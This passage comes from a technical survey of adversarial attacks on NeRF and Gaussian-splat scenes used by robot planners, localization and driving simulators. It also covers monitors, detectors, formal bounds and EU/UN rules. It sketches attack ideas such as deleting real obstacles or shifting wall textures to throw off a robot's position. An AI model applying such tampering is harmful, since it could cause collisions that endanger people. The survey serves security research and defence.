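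Deleting an obstacle breaks this condition because e_map grows from a few centimetres to the distance between the missing obstacle and the nearest surface still in the map. That distance can be wider than any margin the robot could use. Chen's team write that Splat-Nav cannot avoid obstacles it cannot see.

Such a gap is hard to notice in a splat file. An occupancy grid can mark a cell as free, occupied or unknown, but a splat scene records only objects and surfaces. Empty air, a place no camera photographed and a spot where someone deleted an obstacle all look the same in the file.

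### An invented corridor

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot with a radius of 0.3 metres drives along a corridor 2 metres wide. With nothing in the way, it drives down the middle.

An attacker first adds a false post with a radius of 0.2 metres in the middle of the corridor, leaving a gap of 0.8 metres on each side. The robot is 0.6 metres wide, so it can steer through either gap with 0.1 metres to spare on each side. If its software requires a more cautious margin of 0.15 metres on each side, the robot needs a gap of 0.9 metres and finds no route.

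Now suppose the post is real and the attacker deletes it from the scene. The planner sends the robot down the middle, and the robot hits the post when their centres are 0.5 metres apart. A margin of 0.15 metres doesn't change the route, because the middle still has the most clearance from both walls.

In the third case, the corridor is empty and the attacker changes only the colour of some splats on the wall, so that they show a stop sign. The ellipsoids do not move, and the route stays the same.

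| Change to the scene | Free width in the map | Planned route | Image detector run on renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False post added | Two gaps of 0.8 m | Around the post, or none with a 0.15 m margin | May report the false post |
| Real post deleted | 2 m | Straight into the real post | Misses the post |
| Stop sign painted on the wall | 2 m | Unchanged | May report a stop sign |

If the software stops the robot whenever the detector reports a stop sign, the painted sign would change the robot's movement. A detector that uses the live camera would not detect that sign, but it could still detect the deleted post.

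### Finding a position by comparing images

Splat-Nav's positioning program, Splat-Loc, starts from a rough guess, such as the robot's last known pose. It renders a picture and a depth map of the scene from there, then matches keypoints between the rendering and the live camera image. The depth map gives each rendered keypoint a 3D position Xₖ. The program then looks for the pose T that minimises

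Σ ‖π(T, Xₖ) − xₖ‖

where π(T, Xₖ) is the place in the image where the point should appear and xₖ is where the camera sees it. RANSAC discards matches that don't fit the others.

In the flights, the average error was about 4 centimetres and 3 degrees for three of the four goals. For the keyboard, the goal with the failed flight, it was 8 centimetres and 5.6 degrees.

If the scene is false, the program calculates a position relative to false landmarks. One planted sign would probably have little effect on the estimate, since its keypoints are inconsistent with the rest of the room and RANSAC can drop them. To move the estimate, an attacker would have to shift most of the visible landmarks consistently, or attack a place with few landmarks.

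Changing only the colours in a scene might be enough to corrupt the robot's position estimate. Suppose someone leaves the corridor's walls in place but shifts all the posters, marks and stains on them by half a metre along the wall. The robot's position estimate would then be off by half a metre. The robot is 0.6 metres wide and has only 0.15 metres of clearance on each side of a 0.9-metre doorway, so it would hit the frame. Motion sensors could expose a sudden jump of half a metre, but a shift that grew slowly along the corridor would be harder to detect. No one appears to have tried this attack.

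Methods that compare whole pictures are also sensitive to errors in the scene. *Robust 3DGS-based SLAM via Adaptive Kernel Smoothing* (2025) explains that faulty splats can disrupt the alignment between image and map and cause severe drift. Giving noisy measurements less weight, the usual remedy, doesn't help because the error is in the map.

*Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) describes an attack on a different kind of reference map, used by a real mobile robot and drone. Both machines found their position by matching camera frames with 500 stored images.

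The researchers prepared the disturbances in advance and fed one per second into the positioning software while the robots moved outdoors. Over six routes, the position estimates differed more from GPS under attack than without it. The attacker needed access to the robot's software, and the stored images didn't form a NeRF or splat scene.

### Checking a pose against a NeRF

A separate program can check a pose before the robot acts on it. *VERF* (Maggio, Mario and Carlone, 2023) presents two methods for checking whether an estimated position is within a chosen distance of the true one, using only the camera image and a NeRF of the place.

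VERF-PnP renders two pictures from the NeRF, one at the estimated position and one slightly to the right. It compares the two pictures to work out the distance to points in the scene. It then finds the same points in the camera image, so it can calculate how far the real camera is from the estimate.

VERF-Light first finds the direction from the estimated position to the true one. If the tolerance is 5 centimetres, it renders a test picture from 5 centimetres away in that direction. It then measures how far points shift from the rendering at the estimated position to the camera image, and from that same rendering to the test picture. If a point shifts 6 pixels in the camera image and 10 pixels in the test picture, the true position is closer to the estimate than the test position is, so the error is below 5 centimetres.

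The team ran 1,000 checks on each of three datasets.

| Dataset and tolerance | VERF-PnP: correct verdicts | VERF-PnP: wrong poses accepted | VERF-Light: correct verdicts | VERF-Light: wrong poses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small scenes, 5 cm | 91% | 83 of 577 | 93% | 32 of 577 |
| Four-legged robot, 5 cm | 98% | 18 of 579 | 96% | 28 of 579 |
| Rocket flight, 40 m | 97% | 30 of 740 | 85% | 100 of 740 |

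Most mistakes in the two tests with a 5-centimetre tolerance involved poses close to that limit. Each check took less than half a second on a high-end graphics card. The test conditions were favourable because the camera images came from the photographs used to train the NeRF and the pose errors were random.

VERF's monitor checks a robot's estimated pose against a NeRF that is assumed to be correct. If the robot also finds its position using that NeRF, and the walls in it have been shifted, the estimate and the check share the same error and the monitor approves the wrong pose. If the NeRF instead renders a false image at only one viewpoint, the camera image wouldn't match the rendering there, so the monitor might reject a correct pose and stop the robot.

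The monitor doesn't depend on how the robot estimated its pose, so an operator could give the monitor a NeRF built from separate photographs by separate software. A shift in one scene should show up as a disagreement. Maggio and colleagues didn't test a falsified NeRF.

### Scenes that train and test driving systems

A reconstructed street can also affect a car that doesn't carry the scene on board, through the simulator used to test its driving model. *DecoupleGS* (2026) describes a splat-based simulator that renders 45 frames a second and lets a driving model respond to the rendered scene. The paper uses this simulator to test two such models, UniAD and VAD, in increasingly difficult traffic.

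Training on generated scenes can change how a model drives. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained two driving models on dangerous situations designed around each model's weaknesses. In closed-loop tests, the collision rate fell from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent for SparseDrive and from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent for DiffusionDrive. In a reconstructed scene in *RiskStage* (2026), a model trained on risky situations gave way to a crossing vehicle that the original model had detected but hit.

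These teams wanted to make driving safer, but the same influence could do harm. A model might learn the wrong response if someone deleted a parked van from many training scenes or made pedestrians look like part of the road. Neither team tested malicious scenes.

Open-loop tests, which compare a planned path with a fixed recording, might not reveal the damage. In the model-aware study, DiffusionDrive had its lowest collision rate on one open-loop test after extra training on a more general set of dangerous scenes. But its collision rate in the closed-loop test was 38.8 per cent, slightly higher than without that training.

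Colour matters more in a simulator than in Splat-Nav's planner, because the driving model's camera images are rendered from the scene. A false stop sign on a wall could make the simulated car brake. Live sensors offer no protection if the simulator produces both the camera images and the laser readings from the same scene. If an obstacle is missing from that scene, the car can drive through the place where it should be and pass the test. A developer would have to compare the simulation with the original recording, including any laser data, to notice the missing obstacle.

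### The missing closed-loop attack

Searches of research preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment in which an attack on a NeRF or splat scene changed how a robot or vehicle moved. Companies may have run such tests without publishing them.

The attack papers stop earlier: Hull and colleagues at what detectors reported, and Gao and colleagues at the false scene and its depth.

The closest closed-loop evidence comes from cars that share sensor data. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), an attacker sent false data to another car in the CARLA driving simulator. That car perceived, planned and steered in every frame.

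One version of the attack made the targeted car brake for a danger that didn't exist. It worked on 9 of 12 roads and slowed the car by an average of 11.7 kilometres an hour, about half its speed, within a second. The other version made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane, which delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. In the worst case, the targeted car was still travelling at 22 kilometres an hour a tenth of a second before impact.

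These two effects resemble the false post and the deleted post in the corridor. However, the attacker falsified live data, and a stored scene might influence a car that also has its own sensors more or less than falsified live data does. The researchers' defence detected the attack in all 22 runs.

In Splat-Nav's one failed flight, a poor scene led to a wrong movement by accident, but a single accident doesn't show how often a deliberate attack would succeed. The code for Splat-Nav and SAFER-Splat is public, so researchers should be able to test this directly. They could add a fake post to one copy of a scene, delete a real post from another and repaint a third copy, then fly the same routes with each and count detours, stops and collisions.

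### Live sensors, map expiry and cautious planning

Live sensors are the most direct safeguard against a deleted obstacle. The corridor robot needs a distance of v²/2a to stop from speed v with deceleration a. At 1 m/s and 1 m/s², that is half a metre, so a laser scanner that detects the post from 2 metres away leaves 1.5 metres to spare. SAFER-Splat's flights support the general idea, since the drone avoided obstacles using a map it had just built from its own sensors.

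A false obstacle is harder to dismiss. If the map shows a post and the laser finds empty space, the robot can't always trust the laser, because lasers may miss glass. A cautious robot would slow down or ask for help, so the attacker could still delay it. Attackers can also deceive laser scanners, so a second type of sensor is useful.

*Splatblox* (2025) merges camera images and laser scans into a splat-based map for outdoor robots. As with laser positioning, a security check would need the separate camera and laser readings to compare them.

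*Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) proposes linking an attack detector to the robot's choice of movement, so that the robot can choose a safer action when its position looks doubtful. The study concerns place recognition from camera images, so its results don't directly apply to splat scenes.

Map expiry means a robot stops using a scene after a set time. It would limit the harm from moved furniture and unnoticed changes to the scene file. It wouldn't help until the scene expired, and rebuilding the scene from the same poisoned photographs would bring the false object back. Published evidence on how well expiry works against attacks seems to be lacking. A sensible time limit would depend on the place, since a warehouse aisle changes faster than a stairwell.

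Cautious planning has measurably helped with ordinary errors, as the wider clearances in CollisionSplatting show. It can tolerate a wall 5 centimetres out of place, but it can't restore a deleted post, and it makes false obstacles more disruptive. A planner could also treat space as unknown until a live sensor confirms it is empty, and let the robot enter only at a speed that allows it to stop in time. In the invented corridor, the robot would then approach the deleted post slowly enough to see it and brake.

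## What robustness tests measure and what they leave out

No published attack study has measured how a falsified NeRF or splat scene affects a robot's movement, so claims about the robustness of these scenes rest on narrower tests. There are four kinds of test, and a good result in one is weak evidence that a scene would do well in the others.

A corruption test damages the photographs at random, for instance with blur or fog, and measures the average harm. An attack instead searches for the most harmful change within a limit.

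If one in a thousand allowed changes makes a stop sign disappear, a hundred random trials would miss all such changes about 90 per cent of the time. An attacker who can use the model's gradients, however, might find one in a few steps.

Detection tests measure how well a program separates poisoned scenes from clean ones. A formal proof covers every case in a stated set, such as all camera positions within 10 centimetres of a point, but only for the model it analyses.

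### Random damage to the photographs

*Benchmarking Robustness in Neural Radiance Fields* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the first broad corruption test of NeRFs. The team corrupted the training images of eight real scenes in nine ways and those of eight synthetic objects in ten ways, including noise, blur, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. They applied each corruption at three levels of severity. They kept the camera poses correct and compared the renderings with clean images from other viewpoints.

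The table gives PSNR in decibels for the real scenes, averaged over the three levels. Plenoxels stores density and colour in a grid of cells and uses no neural network. The last column gives results for the pretrained network IBRNet after extra training on each scene's photographs.

| Damage | NeRF | Plenoxels | IBRNet | IBRNet, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 27.5 | 25.7 | 27.8 |
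| Gaussian noise | 24.3 | 20.7 | 21.9 | 24.0 |
| Impulse noise | 24.0 | 17.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| Defocus blur | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 19.7 |
| JPEG compression | 25.3 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| Fog | 11.9 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 13.3 |

Fog did by far the most harm, although it is the easiest of these corruptions for image classifiers. The scoring explains part of this result. A NeRF fitted to foggy photographs should render fog, but the team compared the renderings with clear images. Brightening every pixel by a quarter of the full range would give a PSNR of 12 decibels even if the geometry were correct. The scores compare only images, so they don't measure how much of the geometry survived.

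Plenoxels lost twice as much quality to Gaussian noise as the original NeRF did, and Wang and colleagues suggest that explicit representations may not suit badly corrupted photographs. But Plenoxels is only one explicit method, and it did about as well as the NeRF under blur and slightly better in fog. The cause may be a lack of smoothing rather than explicit storage itself, since a network tends to smooth out speckle, while separate cells can each store some of it. Plenoxels also sometimes used far more memory on corrupted photographs because it filled empty space with false density. Poison-splat, a later attack, deliberately caused a similar problem in splats.

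Training IBRNet with AugMix, which blends several distorted versions of a picture, lowered PSNR by 0.35 decibels on clean photographs and by 0.13 on corrupted ones. Developers often use this kind of training, called data augmentation, to make image classifiers more robust. It probably didn't help IBRNet because the distorted views no longer depict one possible 3D scene. Some augmentation did help slightly, since removing IBRNet's usual random crops and flips also lowered its scores. Giving IBRNet a larger image encoder made almost no difference.

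Adversarial training worked much better when Fu and colleagues tested it on IBRNet, but they trained and tested the network on similar attacks, so the result doesn't show that the network would work in fog.

Extra training on corrupted photographs improved IBRNet's results on noisy images but worsened them on images with defocus blur or fog. The team thinks the network learns false geometry from badly damaged views because they are inconsistent with one another.

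In a separate test, Wang and colleagues ran COLMAP on the clean and corrupted photographs. It triangulated about 4,090 points per scene from the clean ones. At the highest severity of corruption, this fell to 3,820 when a tenth of the photographs were corrupted, 2,830 when half were, and 1,430 when all were, a loss of 65 per cent. PoInit-of-View removed more while altering fewer photographs, though in different scenes.

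### Errors in the camera poses

Several tests from 2026 add errors directly to the camera poses. *FlexSplat* (Sabbaghziarani, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a pretrained network that builds a splat model of an object from a few photographs and estimates the poses itself. In a test on 250 objects with four photographs each, the researchers rotated each estimated pose by a random angle before the network used it to collect image features.

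PSNR fell from 29.7 decibels without added noise to 29.5 with 1 degree of noise, 27.6 with 5 degrees and 21.1 with 20 degrees. At 20 degrees, the four photographs gave a worse result than a single photograph did in another test (21.9 decibels).

The small loss at 1 degree is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the estimated cameras were already about 3 degrees off. If the two errors are independent, adding 1 degree raises the typical total only from 3 to about 3.2 degrees. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues rotated the cameras without moving them and measured only image quality. They also chose each camera's error separately, so the errors could partly cancel out. An attacker would prefer errors that add up, like those from PatchPoison's repeated checkerboard.

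CF-Splat (Fang and Zhao, 2026) starts from a finished mesh and known camera poses and calculates only the surface colours. The paper compares it with ordinary splatting in one apartment.

| Added rotation and position noise | Splatting | CF-Splat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1 dB | 29.2 dB |
| 0.1° and 0.5 cm | 26.6 dB | 28.1 dB |
| 0.3° and 2 cm | 23.0 dB | 25.1 dB |
| 1° and 5 cm | 19.6 dB | 21.9 dB |

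The team also added noise to the test cameras, so even a perfect scene would have scored lower. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning a camera by 1 degree shifts the image by about 17 pixels. The scores therefore reflect both damage to the scene and misaligned test images. CF-Splat's advantage also depends on the measure used. At the highest noise level, it scored lower than splatting on structural similarity (0.687 versus 0.714).

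In another test, Fang and Zhao rebuilt the apartment's mesh at four levels of detail, and PSNR barely changed as the shape became less accurate. When the cell size increased from 0.5 to 2 centimetres, the average surface error rose from 8.3 to 9.9 centimetres, but PSNR fell by only 0.1 decibels. With 4-centimetre cells, the error reached 11.8 centimetres. That total increase of 3.5 centimetres could reduce a robot's clearance by the same amount, yet PSNR fell only from 29.2 to 28.5 decibels.

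A scene can also score well because its geometry and estimated cameras are wrong in matching ways, so a test that uses those cameras can miss the error. *OC-GS* (2026) reports a turntable scene that scored 33.4 decibels on its training views with its estimated cameras, but only 14.2 with reference cameras aligned to the scene.

*Triangulation-Free Bundle Adjustment with Graduated Non-Convexity for Camera Pose Refinement* (2026) found similar ambiguity in 18 scenes. In five of them, splats fitted with its refined poses produced better pictures than those fitted with the dataset's reference poses. In one scene, even a twisted set of camera poses produced better pictures than the reference poses. Two training runs with identical poses differed by 0.39 decibels, so smaller differences between pose sources mean little.

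Some methods tolerate pose errors better. *SatSplat* (2026), which reconstructs terrain from satellite images, adjusts the camera parameters during fitting. Random errors of up to 0.04 in the camera matrices barely affected it, but without the adjustment, geometric error rose as soon as noise was added. *SG-Splat* (2026) trains a pretrained network on a mixture of true and estimated poses. Neither test involves an attacker. Adjusting the camera parameters could even make the reconstruction worse if many photographs support the same false pose.

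### How the surroundings change a result

An attack can also work from one viewpoint and fail from another a few steps away. *AdvScene* measures this for printed patches that fool image classifiers and object detectors. It attaches a digital copy of the patch to an object in a splat scene and renders the object from many viewpoints. It uses the scene only for testing and doesn't attack the reconstruction.

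The researchers first compared the method with real patches on seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, using about 305 photographs of each. They also tested the common shortcut of pasting a flat copy of the patch into each picture. The table shows how often the patch fooled a classifier.

| Distance and viewing angle | Real patch | Flat copy | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
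| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

The flat copy fails badly at steep angles because it stays readable where a real patch would be almost edge-on. The paper reports 99.3 per cent overall agreement between *AdvScene* and the real patches, but some of the errors cancel out in that figure. *AdvScene* overstates success by 17 points beyond 3 metres and understates it by 4 points close up.

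The researchers then tested the attack in 59 object scenes and 28 driving scenes. It usually succeeded most often near the viewpoint they had designed the patch for. In the driving scenes, moving the camera one way from that viewpoint often weakened the attack more than moving it the other way, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. Two detectors also failed at different viewpoints in the same scenes. A success rate measured at one junction may therefore not hold at another. The tests used ordinary colour images and did not include laser data or a complete driving system.

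### Detectors that have never seen an attack

A map service may not know which attack to expect. Poison-3DGS, the benchmark by Bui-Huynh and colleagues, tests detectors under that condition. It contains 37 clean splat scenes and 414 poisoned versions of them. Of these versions, 120 use StealthAttack with 30 different false objects. Others use Poison-splat with various pixel budgets and shares of altered photographs. The rest use 3D-GSW or GuardSplat, two methods that hide a watermark in a finished scene.

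The detectors work at four stages:

- The first group looks for signs of editing in each photograph. The most suspicious photograph sets the score for the whole scene, since an attacker may have altered only one.
- The second group checks the geometry from structure from motion, including the sparse point cloud.
- The third group measures how strongly each photograph changes the splats during fitting.
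- The fourth group uses a pretrained network to turn the finished scene into a list of numbers z, and compares it with the average μ of the clean scenes.

The score in the last group is

s = −z · μ

after scaling both lists to length 1, so a higher score means a less typical scene. The team trained none of the detectors on poisoned scenes and gave them no information about the attacks.

The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each attack (0.5 is chance). The last column shows how many clean scenes that detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the poisoned ones.

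| Attack | Stage of the best detector | AUROC | Clean scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthAttack | Fitting | 0.78 | 29 of 37 |
| Poison-splat | Finished scene | 0.81 | 18 of 37 |
| 3D-GSW | Finished scene | 0.69 | 34 of 37 |
| GuardSplat | Finished scene | 0.49 | 36 of 37 |

Even the detector with the best of these results would be hard to use because it raises so many false alarms. If a service received 1,000 scenes, 10 of them poisoned with Poison-splat, the detector would catch 9 or 10 of the poisoned scenes but also flag about 480 clean ones. For StealthAttack, a detector that examines the photographs had nearly the same AUROC as the one in the table (0.77) and fewer false alarms (23 of 37).

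### Why the evidence can appear late

Poison-splat changes the photographs, but no detector that examined the photographs did better than chance at identifying the attack. The evidence of the attack is clearest in the finished scene, which contains all the extra splats. A watermark added after fitting can't leave evidence in the earlier stages.

Examining a finished scene is too late to prevent the harm from Poison-splat, because the server has already used the memory and time that the attacker wanted to waste. The two detectors that ran during fitting scored only 0.54 and 0.60 on this attack, but they measured how strongly the photographs changed the splats. Tracking the growth in the number of splats would be a more direct check, although normal numbers vary greatly between scenes.

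The best StealthAttack result may also depend on an optional part of the attack, the random noise that StealthAttack adds to the other photographs. Bui-Huynh and colleagues attribute the evidence that appears during fitting to this noise. An attacker who knew about the detector could leave the noise out and still succeed in most scenes, but the benchmark doesn't test attackers who adapt in this way.

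The 414 versions come from only 37 places, so they are not 414 independent tests. The finished-scene detectors also need a collection of clean scenes for comparison, and an unusual but clean scene might look suspicious. The scoring may also have worked against these detectors, because the team left each clean scene out of the average when scoring it but describes no such step for the poisoned versions. A poisoned version that hardly differs from its original could then look more normal than the original, which would push the AUROC below 0.5.

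### Whether a watermark is poison

3D-GSW and GuardSplat are meant to help owners protect their work by watermarking their splat scenes. Bui-Huynh and colleagues count any unauthorised change to a splat scene as poisoning, which excludes a watermark added by the owner. GuardSplat also preserves the scene's geometry and appearance, so a robot would probably follow the same route with or without the watermark.

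Watermarks are still a useful test of whether hidden edits to a finished file can be detected. GuardSplat's watermark mainly changes the directional colour coefficients, which DAGGER also edits to fool an object detector. But missing a harmless watermark is a different kind of failure from missing a false pedestrian, so an overall score that combines them, as the benchmark's does for finished scenes, is hard to interpret. A map service that buys watermarked scenes would count a detected watermark as a false alarm.

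### Proving what a camera can see

Testing a scene from sampled viewpoints can miss an illusion that is visible only within a few degrees of viewing angle. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on each pixel's value that hold for every camera pose within a chosen range. It produces two images, one showing the lower limit for each pixel and one showing the upper limit.

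The method replaces exact numbers in the splat renderer with upper and lower limits and carries them through every step. In the example of the red stop sign behind the blue van, suppose both have an opacity between 0.90 and 0.95 from every camera pose in the range. The sign's weight in the pixel is

(1 − α_van) α_sign

so it must lie between 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 and 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. No camera in the range can see more than a trace of the sign.

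Sorting the splats by depth is harder to handle, because their order can change as the camera moves. Li and colleagues avoid sorting by comparing the splats in pairs:

C = Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ Πⱼ (1 − αⱼ [dᵢ > dⱼ])

Here dᵢ is the depth of splat i. The bracket equals 1 if splat j is closer to the camera than splat i, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the same colour as sorting but produces tighter limits. The team also bound the error in inverting the matrix that describes each splat's shape. They prove that the final limits contain every picture the renderer could produce from the chosen range of poses.

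These limits can be too wide to be useful. Calculating them for an 80 by 80 pixel picture of a toy bulldozer, with camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, took 45 minutes. The average gap between the two limits was 0.85, on a scale where the gap between black and white is 1.73, while sampled pictures varied by only 0.31. At the worst pixel, the gap reached 1.73, so the proof ruled out no colours.

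Long, thin splats make the limits much wider, and discouraging them during training improved the results. An attacker might be able to make the proof useless by adding such splats, but the paper doesn't test this. The method also gives each splat one fixed colour, so it doesn't directly cover colour that changes with viewing direction. It can accept a range of colours for each splat, which might be a way to account for those changes.

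Even a tight proof applies only to the stored scene, as does Splat-Nav's collision guarantee. If an attacker deletes the van from the file, the same method will correctly prove that a red stop sign is visible in the stored scene to every camera in the range. Li and colleagues leave verifying complete closed-loop systems to future work.

### What the tests cover

The table compares the main tests. An "adaptive attacker" changes the attack to get around a defence. A dash means the test has no attacker.

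| Test | Representation | Attacker's access | Physical or digital | What researchers measured | Adaptive attacker | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser spoofing | Point clouds | Roadside device | Both | Position | Yes, against marked pulses | No |
| Online road-map attacks | Lane lines | Roadside light or patch | Both | Map, planned path | Not reported | No |
| PoInit-of-View | Points, NeRF, splats | 60% of photographs | Digital | Registration, images | No | No |
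| IPA-NeRF | NeRF | Training process | Digital | Images | No | No |
| StealthAttack | Splats | One photograph, initial points | Digital | Images | No | No |
| Poison-splat | Splats | Most photographs | Digital | Memory, time, images | Mild tests only | No |
| AdvSplat | Splats from pretrained networks | Input photographs, plus weights or queries | Digital | Images | No | No |
| MVAP-G | Points from a pretrained network | Input photographs and weights | Digital | Geometry | No | No |
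| GhostSplat | Splats from pretrained networks | Weights and input photographs | Digital | Images, depth | Yes, against one filter | No |
| Printed disc | Points from a pretrained network | Objects in the scene | Both | Camera direction | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | NeRF, grid, pretrained networks | None | Digital | Images | – | No |
| Sabbaghziarani and colleagues | Splats from a pretrained network | None | Digital | Images | – | No |
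| Fang and Zhao | Mesh, splats | None | Digital | Images, mesh error | – | No |
| Bui-Huynh and colleagues | Splats | Depends on the attack | Digital | Detection | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Splats | None | Digital | Limits on images | – | No |
| *AdvScene* | Splats, as a test site | Printed patch | Both | Classifier and detector errors | No | No |
| Splat-Nav flights | Splats | None | Physical | Collisions | – | Yes |

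The tests include no closed-loop attack, and few studies of attacks on learned scenes measure the effect on geometry, which most planners rely on. Few tests include attackers who adapt to the defence, so it is hard to know how long any of the proposed defences would last.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires AI systems it classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. These categories cover much of what an attacker could do to a pretrained reconstruction network. But the article doesn't specify how large a pixel change a system must withstand, what detection rate it must reach or how much geometric error is acceptable, and it includes no test for reconstructed scenes. A plain splat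 file contains no neural network and may not count as an AI system on its own.

The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists and on 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under the new dates, developers do not have to comply yet.

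Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act leaves them to vehicle law but requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to test their security measures before a vehicle type is approved. In the EU, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Its list of threats includes manipulated vehicle data and false messages, so a carmaker might have to consider a tampered map file. The regulation leaves the choice of test to the manufacturer and the approval authority.

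EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, comes closest to requiring a check of reconstructed scenes. Manufacturers that use simulation as evidence of safety must show that their simulation tools are credible, partly by comparing simulated results with physical tests. That comparison could expose a simulated street that differs from the real one, but the regulation has no test for splat or NeRF scenes and doesn't require anyone to try deleting an obstacle from one.
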